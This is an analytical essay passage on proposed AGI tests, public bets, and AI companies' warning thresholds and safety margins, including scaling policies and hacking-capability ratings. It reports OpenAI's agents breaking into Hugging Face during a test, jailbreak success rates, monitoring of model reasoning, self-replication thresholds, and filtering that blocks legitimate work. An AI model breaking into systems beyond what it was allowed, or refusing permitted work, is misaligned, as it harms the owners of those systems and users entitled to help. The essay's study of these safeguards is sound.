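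Self-pollution is a problem here too. Second Thoughts points out that once many AIs can spot a profitable product, competition will remove the profit. An AI might therefore fail the test a year after an equally good one passed. An AI could also make its million by defrauding customers, so the test itself could do harm. In early 2026, shoppers could still cheat models that were running a vending machine, so those models were presumably some way from passing. But a system that can hire suppliers, persuade customers and manage money for months already has many of the skills it would need to cause serious trouble, so a pass might not leave much time to respond.

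*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that is closer to ordinary employment. The subject, an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Nobody tells the subject in advance what the work will be, because developers tend to tune their models to any test set they can see.

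Keeping the job secret doesn't help much if the judge sets only one. A judge who chose call-centre work might pass a system that a company had built for call centres. Success at several unrelated jobs would be much better evidence. Even then, each job lasts only a few days, whereas Ng's definition of AGI covers any intellectual task a person can do, including those that take months.

Ng wants to deflate hype rather than warn anyone. He worries that students are avoiding some subjects because they expect AGI soon, and he would welcome a contest that every AI failed. An AI that could do whatever remote job a judge picked could presumably also do much of a hacker's or an AI researcher's job, so a pass would probably come too late to be a useful warning. *AI fire alarm scenarios* similarly predicts that AI employees will cause a few spectacular problems, but too shortly before full human-level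 AI to give much warning.

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, calls an AI "minimal AGI" if it can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He suggests testing for it in two stages. First, the AI has to match typical people on a broad set of tasks. Then a team of people spends a month or more looking for an ordinary cognitive task it can't do. If they find none, they accept that it is general.

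A narrow system would have very little chance in the second stage, because the testers look for exactly the gaps that such a system has. The testers' findings could also make arguments about AGI more productive. Planned Obsolescence describes one in which Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, and Ajeya Cotra and others disagreed. A list of simple things that Opus 4.5 couldn't do would have given them something definite to discuss.

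But the search makes the test late, because a model that could break into a company's computers would still fail if it had a single lasting weakness, such as forgetting what happened last week. Legg has said there is about a 50% chance that a system will pass, and so count as minimal AGI, by 2028. That forecast doesn't cover how long people will have afterwards.

### Canaries

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, came close to stating the whole dilemma in a 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces with a critic's comments. He didn't accept victories at games as a warning, because people had done most of the work of setting up the problem for the machine. He didn't accept the Turing test either, because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence. He wanted something in between and called it a canary, after the birds that miners took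 underground to detect bad air. He proposed four:

- AI formulates its own learning problems, as a teenager does who wants to drive, takes lessons and notices that parking needs more practice.
- Self-driving cars reach human level.
- AI doctors do a doctor's whole job, including interviewing patients and consulting colleagues.
- An assistant such as Alexa can have a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

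The self-driving car seems the weakest of these tests, because a system could drive excellently and still be unable to do anything else. But *New article from Oren Etzioni* notes that developers would have to solve some limited safety problems before anyone could use self-driving cars or AI doctors in practice. This does not necessarily mean that those solutions would also work for AGI.

Etzioni claimed that once an AI passed one of his tests, which he called canaries, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. His critic agreed that an AI doctor would be a sign of AGI, but only because it would require so many abilities that AGI would then be close. The critic argued that the preparations might take many years, so people should start before an AI passes any of the tests. He compared Etzioni's position to cutting the budget for pandemic preparation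 until a local outbreak starts to spread.

ChatGPT met the condition for Etzioni's conversation canary in November 2022, if nothing had met it earlier. Four years later, people still disagree about whether AGI exists, so Etzioni may have been right that there would be time to take the precautions he listed, but few people treated ChatGPT as the signal to start. The driving canary is harder to judge. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a car that only works in certain areas drives as well as a person.

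Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, looked for a more systematic method, which has three steps:

1. Ask experts what current AI methods can't do, and turn each limitation into a milestone.
2. Have them draw a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow progress on B.
3. Choose as canaries the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, or those that block the only route to something important.

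They applied this to limitations that 25 experts had named in interviews and found three candidates. The first is the ability to represent the world as separate, abstract parts that can be recombined, which they expected to help with grammar and mathematics. The second is flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned. The third is the ability to use ideas that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or a person's intentions.

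Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, without a panel of experts, and call the result "far from definitive". Their canaries are also abilities rather than tests, so someone would still have to decide what counts as having one. A chatbot that looks up old notes in a database has a memory of sorts, but probably not the flexible kind they meant. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories in 2025, so by that measure the memory canary had not been triggered months before an AI completed a full simulated network attack.

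The arrows don't show how long each step will take either. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that progress after a canary could be very rapid, and suggest that later graphs include timescales. They also acknowledge that a good map of what AI still lacks might help researchers develop AI faster.

In 2020, Richard Ngo asked online for achievements that people had claimed would be warning signs of AGI. One reply in *What achievements have people claimed will be warning signs* recommended a list by AI Impacts of reasons people give for thinking that current methods won't lead to human-level AI. Each reason implies a possible warning sign. For example, if someone says that current methods can't build good causal models, then an AI that builds them would be a warning sign.

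Sceptics will find it harder to dismiss a sign of progress if it comes from their own claims about what AI lacks. But a sceptic who thinks AI needs causal models may think it needs ten other things too, and those doubts may still be sound after AI builds good causal models. The claims are also vague, and nobody has said how long before AGI any of them would be proved wrong.

### The Olympiad bet

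The bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-documented case of a proposed task that AI has since done. In late 2021, they were arguing about whether AI progress would be gradual and wanted a question on which they would make different predictions. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day.

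In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth. He had first guessed that a gold medal was much more than five years away, but he raised the probability that same week after looking up past problems and the scores that had earned medals.

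Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed to treat Yudkowsky's probability of an AI winning gold as exactly 16% and to keep score in bits, a measure of evidence in which one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. Christiano's probability was 8%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit. If no AI won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would be 92/84, or about 1.1, which would earn him only about an eighth of a bit. If the bet was a fair test of their views, someone who had trusted them equally beforehand should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal.

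Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. By Bayes' rule, these changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. So he expected the medal to be modest evidence, about as strong as a pass on the weakest test in the earlier examples.

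He also said the bet would reveal little about their larger disagreement, because it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. AI mathematics had no clear trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in it, so a surprise there wouldn't refute his view that progress is gradual in crowded fields. They had chosen the question because they had found few others on which they clearly disagreed.

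A narrow system might also have won gold. Computers can solve many geometry problems by converting them into algebra, and some other kinds of Olympiad problem are nearly as mechanical. One commenter, who had won a silver medal and served on the jury of a similar contest, pointed out that a specialised program might have earned 35 of the 42 points in 2015 without being able to start the sixth problem. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a forecasting market on the bet, Christiano estimated that solving the easier types of problem would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years. A program that could solve those types would have had a 34% to 59% chance of winning at least one gold in the four contests it could enter.

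In 2024, Google DeepMind reached the silver standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems it had built for mathematics. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold standard. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the model had worked under the same rules as the students, with no internet or other tools, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Wei also stressed that OpenAI hadn't used a narrow method designed for this task. Google DeepMind announced its own gold-standard result within days. Both systems solved the first five of the six problems.

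Christiano confirmed that he had lost the gold-medal bet. His other prediction, that no AI would solve the hardest problem, was correct in 2025. He had said beforehand that this combination would change his mind in the same direction but by less. Before the contest, he had written on the forecasting market that public progress in AI mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

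Other people seem to have changed their minds less systematically. Someone who read the discussion after the result complained of losing track of what the two men had originally disagreed about. Another bettor had worried about this in advance. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, he discussed how to make people update when they lose such a bet. He also seemed to expect that little of fundamental importance would be left once AI could beat people at mathematics.

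The gold medal did not show that the winning models were general. Months later, the best systems still couldn't organise the decoration of a bathroom. But if Wei's claim about the method is true, the result is important, because a gold medal for a broadly trained language model suggests that the same training could help with other tasks. A program that turned geometry into algebra would have counted equally under the terms of the bet, but its gold medal would have been a narrow achievement, like Deep Blue's victory.

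Solving Olympiad problems isn't dangerous, and neither man had said that it would give a particular amount of warning. Models solved them about nine months before AISI reported the first complete attack on its simulated network, and 14 months before OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking. Training models to reason for longer may have improved both their mathematics and their hacking. The Olympiad result would have been a useful warning, but nobody had planned to treat it as one, and a single case can't show that the gap would be similar next time.

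### Two bets on lists of tasks

In April 2022, someone claimed online that there was more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this was badly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of these seven things would happen before 2026:

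- AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.
- AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves over 80% of the competition-level programming problems in APPS.
- AI wins an Olympiad gold medal.
- A company spends about $1 billion worth of computing, or more than 10³⁰ operations, on training one model.
- A robot washes dishes and puts them away at nearly human speed, without breaking any.
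- Tesla's self-driving cars make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They also offered a version that ran until 2030, in which the other side would risk $3 to win $1. Critics noted that someone who believed the original claim, which gave a 30% chance to something different, had no particular reason to accept either offer. The even bet is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the chance of two or more events is above 50%, and the 2030 bet requires a chance above 75%.

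Barnett and Besiroglu thought all seven would be trivial for an AGI and easy for anything close to one. They found it hard to believe that AGI could be near while AI still couldn't wash dishes. One critic replied that an AI might become dictator of every country on Earth without being able to wash dishes. The person who made the original claim described how this could happen if an AI were extremely good at software engineering but understood the physical world hardly better than the AI of 2022 did. That looks more plausible now that AI is much better at hacking than at housework.

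Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December of that year, both more than two years before the deadline. AI also won its Olympiad gold within the period of the bet. But they would lose if just two of the seven events happened, even if different systems were responsible, so a mathematics program and a programming tool would have been enough. Barnett later called the bet a bad one even for someone who expected AGI to take a long time. He noted, for example, that random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so 80% isn't a sign of great competence, and that the trend already pointed above 90%. He had also thought from the start that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. His concession shows that he had misjudged the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that AGI was near.

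Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made a more ambitious bet in December 2024. Gary Marcus is a prominent sceptic about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
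2. Do the same for new novels, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
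8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays in the same way.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries in the same way.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage is still open. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. On those stakes alone, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance, though there were only 54 of them.

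Both men agree that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality. They allow some tailoring, up to roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, but not ten completely separate systems. A company could use that budget to train a model specifically for legal briefs or video games. Using new films and novels is a better safeguard, since a model can't have read reviews of them in training.

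The list is probably too demanding to serve as a warning. An AI that did the other seven tasks perfectly would still need to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery, and hardly any human has managed one of these. The three would also indicate very different levels of danger. A great screenplay needn't worry anyone, but an AI that made paradigm-shifting discoveries with little human help would probably have crossed the danger threshold already. The judges may also take months to decide, so a win for Brundage could become official long after AI had met the standard.

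### Why good bets can make poor warnings

An event can be a useful warning even if no one disagrees about it enough to bet, as long as it comes at a useful time before the danger. If Christiano and Yudkowsky had both been sure that an AI would break into a small company's network two years before one could shut down a power grid, they couldn't have bet on it, but the break-in would have been an excellent warning. People who look for disagreements tend to find them on subjects that neither side has studied closely, such as Olympiad mathematics.

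Some bets and tests are designed to avoid earlier mistakes. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. Ng doesn't reveal the task in advance, and the Olympiad has new problems every year, so a system can't memorise the answers. But the kinds of Olympiad problem are predictable, and a gold medal is good publicity, so companies had a strong incentive to prepare for it. Nobody has the same incentive to train a robot to make coffee in strangers' kitchens. AI may therefore pass famous tests sooner than obscure ones, for reasons that have little to do with how general or dangerous it is.

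| Proposal | Task | How a narrow system might pass | Expected lead time | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wozniak | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | Train only for coffee | None stated | No widely accepted pass |
| Goertzel | Earn a degree as a robot student | Choose a course it has already read | None stated | No widely accepted pass |
| Suleyman | Turn $100,000 into $1 million | Luck or fraud | None stated, but meant to precede AGI | No widely accepted pass |
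| Ng | Do several days of undisclosed remote work | The judge picks its one job | None stated | No widely accepted pass |
| Legg | Match typical people, then survive a search for failures | Very difficult | None stated | No widely accepted pass |
| Etzioni | Four canaries, including AI doctors | A car that can only drive | "Ample time" | Conversation achieved, driving disputed |
| Cremer and Whittlestone | Three abilities that unlock others | A loose definition, such as a database for memory | None stated, possibly short | No agreed tests |
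| Reply to Ngo | Do what sceptics say current methods can't | Overcome one limit of many | None stated | No agreed tests |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky | Olympiad gold by 2025 | Specialise in mechanical problems | None stated | Gold in July 2025 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | Two of seven events before 2026 | Two specialised programs | None stated | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Tailor a model to each task | None stated | Still open |

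## Warning thresholds with a safety margin

Few of the people who proposed these milestones said what anyone should do when an AI reached one. AI companies and some policy researchers instead list the abilities that would be dangerous, whether or not the system counts as AGI, and set a warning threshold some way below each. The distance between the threshold and the dangerous ability is the safety margin. If it is big enough, people can prepare even if they never agree on what general intelligence is.

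### Karnofsky's tripwires

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes a way to choose which abilities should trigger safeguards. He builds on "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. A tripwire capability is the "if" part, an ability serious enough to trigger strong and costly safeguards. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose promises he discusses.

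He suggests five criteria for a good tripwire:

- There is a plausible way for the ability to cause harm. If a company released a model with this ability widely and without safeguards, society would face a new risk.
- Reducing the risk may require safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. If there is a cheap fix, developers should just use it now.
- Without those safeguards, the damage could be enormous. He looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
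- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a very hard test.
- A model might have the ability fairly soon.

None of these criteria mentions generality. The damage criterion excludes many abilities that sound alarming. For example, an AI that was very good at fraud would cause some early losses, but banks would then spend more on detecting fraud, perhaps with AI, so total losses might stay below the limit. Lead time matters because of the criterion about slow safeguards. When Karnofsky was writing, nobody knew how to make a model that users couldn't trick into helping them, so a developer who started work on this only when a model became dangerous would probably finish too late.

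He arrives at six tripwires and sketches a hard test for each:

| Dangerous ability | Hard test |
|---|---|
| Advise a non-expert well enough to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Guide beginners through harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty |
| Raise several modest state weapons programmes to the level of top experts | Help moderately skilled scientists do harmless work that normally takes top experts |
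| Raise a modest state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Help similar staff break into organisations that have agreed to it |
| Greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws | See how much faster specialists find flaws with the model's help |
| Make professional persuasion far cheaper for each person persuaded | Compare it with ordinary campaigning in a trial with volunteers |
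| Automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Do the work of AI researchers, or look for faster progress in AI |

A model would reach the AI research tripwire if it could do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company for about the same total cost. AI would also reach it by dramatically speeding up progress in any other way, compared with the pace from 2022 to 2024. The second condition is sensible because AI progress could start to accelerate while people still did part of the research.

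Karnofsky estimates that the top teams have at most a few hundred researchers each, and that copies of one model could do the work of hundreds of thousands. Dangerous abilities in other fields might then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. He also expects AI to become good at AI research before other kinds of research, because developers want this most, experiments give quick results and little of the work is physical. A model that reached the AI research tripwire would so be an early sign of similar ability in other fields, such as robotics. But a model that reached it would already have the dangerous ability in AI research itself, so any warning of that has to come from easier tests.

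### Limit evaluations

In 2024, companies mostly tested for dangerous abilities with fairly easy tasks, such as questions about biology. That was reasonable while models did badly on them. To prepare for models that do well, Karnofsky proposed designing the hardest test first. This test, called a limit evaluation, is the hardest test of a dangerous ability that someone could in principle run within about a year and use to make decisions. Testers can then design tests that are easier to run and measure abilities a model needs to pass the limit evaluation.

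He would interpret the results roughly as follows:

1. If a model fails a cheap test of something the dangerous ability requires, it probably lacks the dangerous ability.
2. If it passes the cheap test, it may still lack the ability, so testers need a harder test.
3. If it passes the limit evaluation, it might still lack the ability, because a controlled test differs from the real world. But no harder test is available, so the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act.

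As with the ARC puzzles, an easy test can therefore be excellent for reassurance and nearly useless as an alarm.

Treating a model as dangerous after it passes the limit evaluation is a decision rule that doesn't depend on proof that the model could do harm. Without this rule, a developer whose model had passed every test could still argue that no test is like the real world, and carry on.

A limit evaluation can also take so long that, like a robot student's degree, it ends after developers have built much more capable models. Karnofsky therefore treats limit evaluations as a backstop and a target for designing cheaper tests. The randomised trial of beginners in a laboratory is probably the closest thing to one so far, but too few participants finished to support firm conclusions.

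### How big the margin should be

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined its safety margin in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without improvements in methods. Anthropic aimed for its tests to give a warning while effective compute still had to grow about sixfold to reach the level that worried the company. It promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and also every three months.

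Suppose the warning level is 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6 units. In the worst case, a model is just below 1 unit when Anthropic tests it, so the test gives no warning. The next test comes at just under 4 units, when the model is well past the warning level. The sixfold buffer covers this fourfold gap between tests and leaves room for effective compute to grow by another half, so training can continue while people run the tests.

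We can convert this into time if we know how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth a year as an illustration. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes nearly ten months, and the last factor of 1.5 takes about two months. If the pace doubled, those times would shrink to five months and about five weeks. METR thinks the pace had roughly doubled at Anthropic by October 2026. The times could be much shorter within a single large training run.

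Anthropic, unlike a government relying on the lead-time formula, could give itself more time. Its 2023 policy required it to pause training if a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, although a pause would not have stopped its competitors. If a model had already passed the danger level, staff would immediately restrict access to it and executives would consider deleting it.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, after about a year, explaining that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how big a buffer should be. The company also lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because teams had been running frequent tests instead of improving them. It stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required a general argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

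By July 2026, the policy had neither a fixed testing interval in effective compute nor a numerical buffer. Anthropic kept a list of dangerous abilities matched with safeguards, and it now promises a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. It concedes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research may make sense. The company was right that nobody knew how much extra ability a sixfold increase would bring, but it responded by removing the number when it could have chosen a larger one.

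Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" for much the same purpose. One of them, which Karnofsky quotes, covers a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The company's tests should trigger an alert before a model reaches a critical level, so that staff have time to plan a response.

The margin can also be a difference in risk. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* tentatively suggests setting each warning threshold at a hundredth of the risk of the next. If the higher threshold were a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster from a model without safeguards, the lower one would be 1 in a million. Risk is closer to what people care about than computing power is, but measuring it this way requires estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. Two careful teams' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100, which is as large as the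 margin itself.

### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, have two warning levels for hacking, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

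According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing a Critical model, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The rules also call for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI used both levels in 2026:

| Date | What happened |
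|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treats as High for hacking |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into the company Hugging Face during a hacking test |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest paused training run |
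| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra |
| 27 October | Help Net Security reports that a much cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, is also Critical |

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution and applied that level's safeguards without having shown that the model had reached it. In August, OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra and slowed its work before finishing the tests. This approach is close to Karnofsky's rule for limit evaluations. It also handles uncertainty better than waiting for a central estimate to pass a limit, which would have let a government ignore METR's results for Opus 4.6.

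### Whether seven months was enough

The first Critical rating for hacking came just under seven months after the first High one. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards with each release in that time. When it tested whether models could be tricked into helping with forbidden hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working on Astra, someone who tried ten would still have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers (programs that detect misuse), monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, and limits its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

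OpenAI considered this enough to release Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. But the company evidently wasn't ready when the first signs of Critical ability appeared, since it had to pause training while it improved the isolation of its systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the July break-in and the early evidence about Astra as OpenAI's reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

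More time might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved, and it had not yet rated any other model Critical, so the attack happened while its models were officially below that threshold. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI also believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards in July but wasn't applying them to its own experiments.

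Seven months was short for everyone else. In the earlier invented example, a government needed nine months to prepare, and passing a law often takes longer. Companies that run hospitals or power grids also need time to fix weaknesses in their software. They could have started in February, but a High rating doesn't show how soon a Critical model will follow.

Only eight weeks later, by 27 October, OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Terra available to everyone on ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI rates Terra Critical and says it matches Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. Terra keeps the protections OpenAI built for Astra. A downloadable model would have much weaker protection, because users can remove its safeguards. In July, a downloadable model matched a leading model's result on AISI's simulated network from less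 than seven months earlier. If the same gap held for Astra, which is a big assumption, anyone could have a comparable model by the spring of 2027.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in advance

A warning can also come from a forecast. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly caused by automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth in one year, as much as in two normal years.

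Anthropic relied on the part about what it expected within months. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes documents that Anthropic filed with the US financial regulator before its stock market listing. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it might soon reach the threshold, and by 10 November it had decided that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. One day before that filing, Anthropic had said its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

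A safety margin is meant to allow action on expectations, but the margin in this case may have been very small. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-defined tasks had already doubled by October. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* also reports an admission that the company hadn't always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one again.

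Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. The policy commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, to recording all critical work on AI development and searching the records for signs of trouble, and to publishing reports that outsiders review. Anthropic must delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It will rarely have such evidence while the leading companies are only months apart.

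Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted these changes, and he considered six weeks substantial in such a close race.

### The cost of acting too early

A safety margin has drawbacks even when the danger is real, because people lose the use of a model before it has done any harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring needs about 20% more computing power.

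In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi mentions that Amodei counts very aggressive filtering of biology questions among the decisions that cost Anthropic a lot. The filtering may also keep a student from getting help with homework on viruses.

False alarms are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and a monitor stops 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. Of a million users, it would stop 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so about 1% of those it stopped would be attackers. Making the monitor less sensitive would stop fewer innocent people but let more attackers through.

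The most serious drawback may be the loss to defenders, because a model that can find flaws in software can also help people fix them. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that Amodei considers this typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. If a company withholds its best hacking model from everyone, hospitals and banks can't use it to find flaws in their own systems. Giving vetted defenders access first, as OpenAI plans to do, seems a reasonable compromise, though it still leaves out small organisations that nobody has vetted.

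These drawbacks are a good reason to match the safeguard to the strength of the evidence. A false alarm that leads a company to restrict some hacking requests for a month does much less harm than one that leads it to abandon a model. Karnofsky designed tripwires for the burdensome safeguards, so lighter ones can begin well before a model reaches a tripwire.

### Thresholds that change as they approach

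Conversely, a company may change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. In 2024, the company decided that this level of ability didn't justify those safeguards and should instead trigger further checks. It added a threshold for AI research at the same time, split it in two in 2025, and revised it in April and July 2026. In the notes to the July version, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

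Some of these revisions were probably improvements, since people who write a rule before anyone has built the dangerous system will get some things wrong. The July revision, for example, clarifies that Anthropic hasn't reached the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays steady because everything else is getting harder. The distinction is sensible, but outsiders can hardly check how much of the pace comes from AI.

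The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safety work fell too far behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of ability. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, supported the change.

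Anthropic argues that the least careful companies would set the pace, so a pause by a careful one could make the world less safe. This may be true, but Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it applies even when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to keep it. It did introduce some goals that people can check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan for the company to find ways around its own biological safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for them in return for rewards. Anthropic completed this in October 2026, almost three months early.

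OpenAI was also rewriting its rules in August 2026, just as Astra approached Critical. Its next steps were stricter than before in at least some respects. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own standards. But OpenAI can tighten its rules in a month, so it could also loosen them that quickly.

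One remedy is to have someone else set the thresholds. Amodei has proposed a law that would require independent testing and let regulators block a company from training or releasing a model. Hours later, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed that companies share a series of capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

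OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. Perplexity resembles Anthropic's effective compute, which the company could also track by how well its models predicted text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same.

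### Tests that are dangerous to run

Some limit evaluations would be disastrous if testers ran them literally. The most direct test of whether a model can help a beginner make and release a biological weapon is to have a beginner try it with the model's help. Karnofsky suggests harmless substitute tasks. Volunteers could work with a microbe that presents similar difficulties but can't spread between people, and could concentrate on the hardest parts of the process. For hacking, testers could attack organisations that have agreed to it, then explain to them how they got in.

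One precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory ran in the 1960s to learn how easily another country could develop nuclear weapons. It asked physicists with new doctorates to design one, giving them basic support but no classified information, and they produced a design that experts considered workable. The laboratory learned this without anyone having to build a bomb. But the design was dangerous information, so even the substitute task created something the laboratory had to protect. OpenAI had a similar problem when Astra, during testing, found previously unknown flaws in real software.

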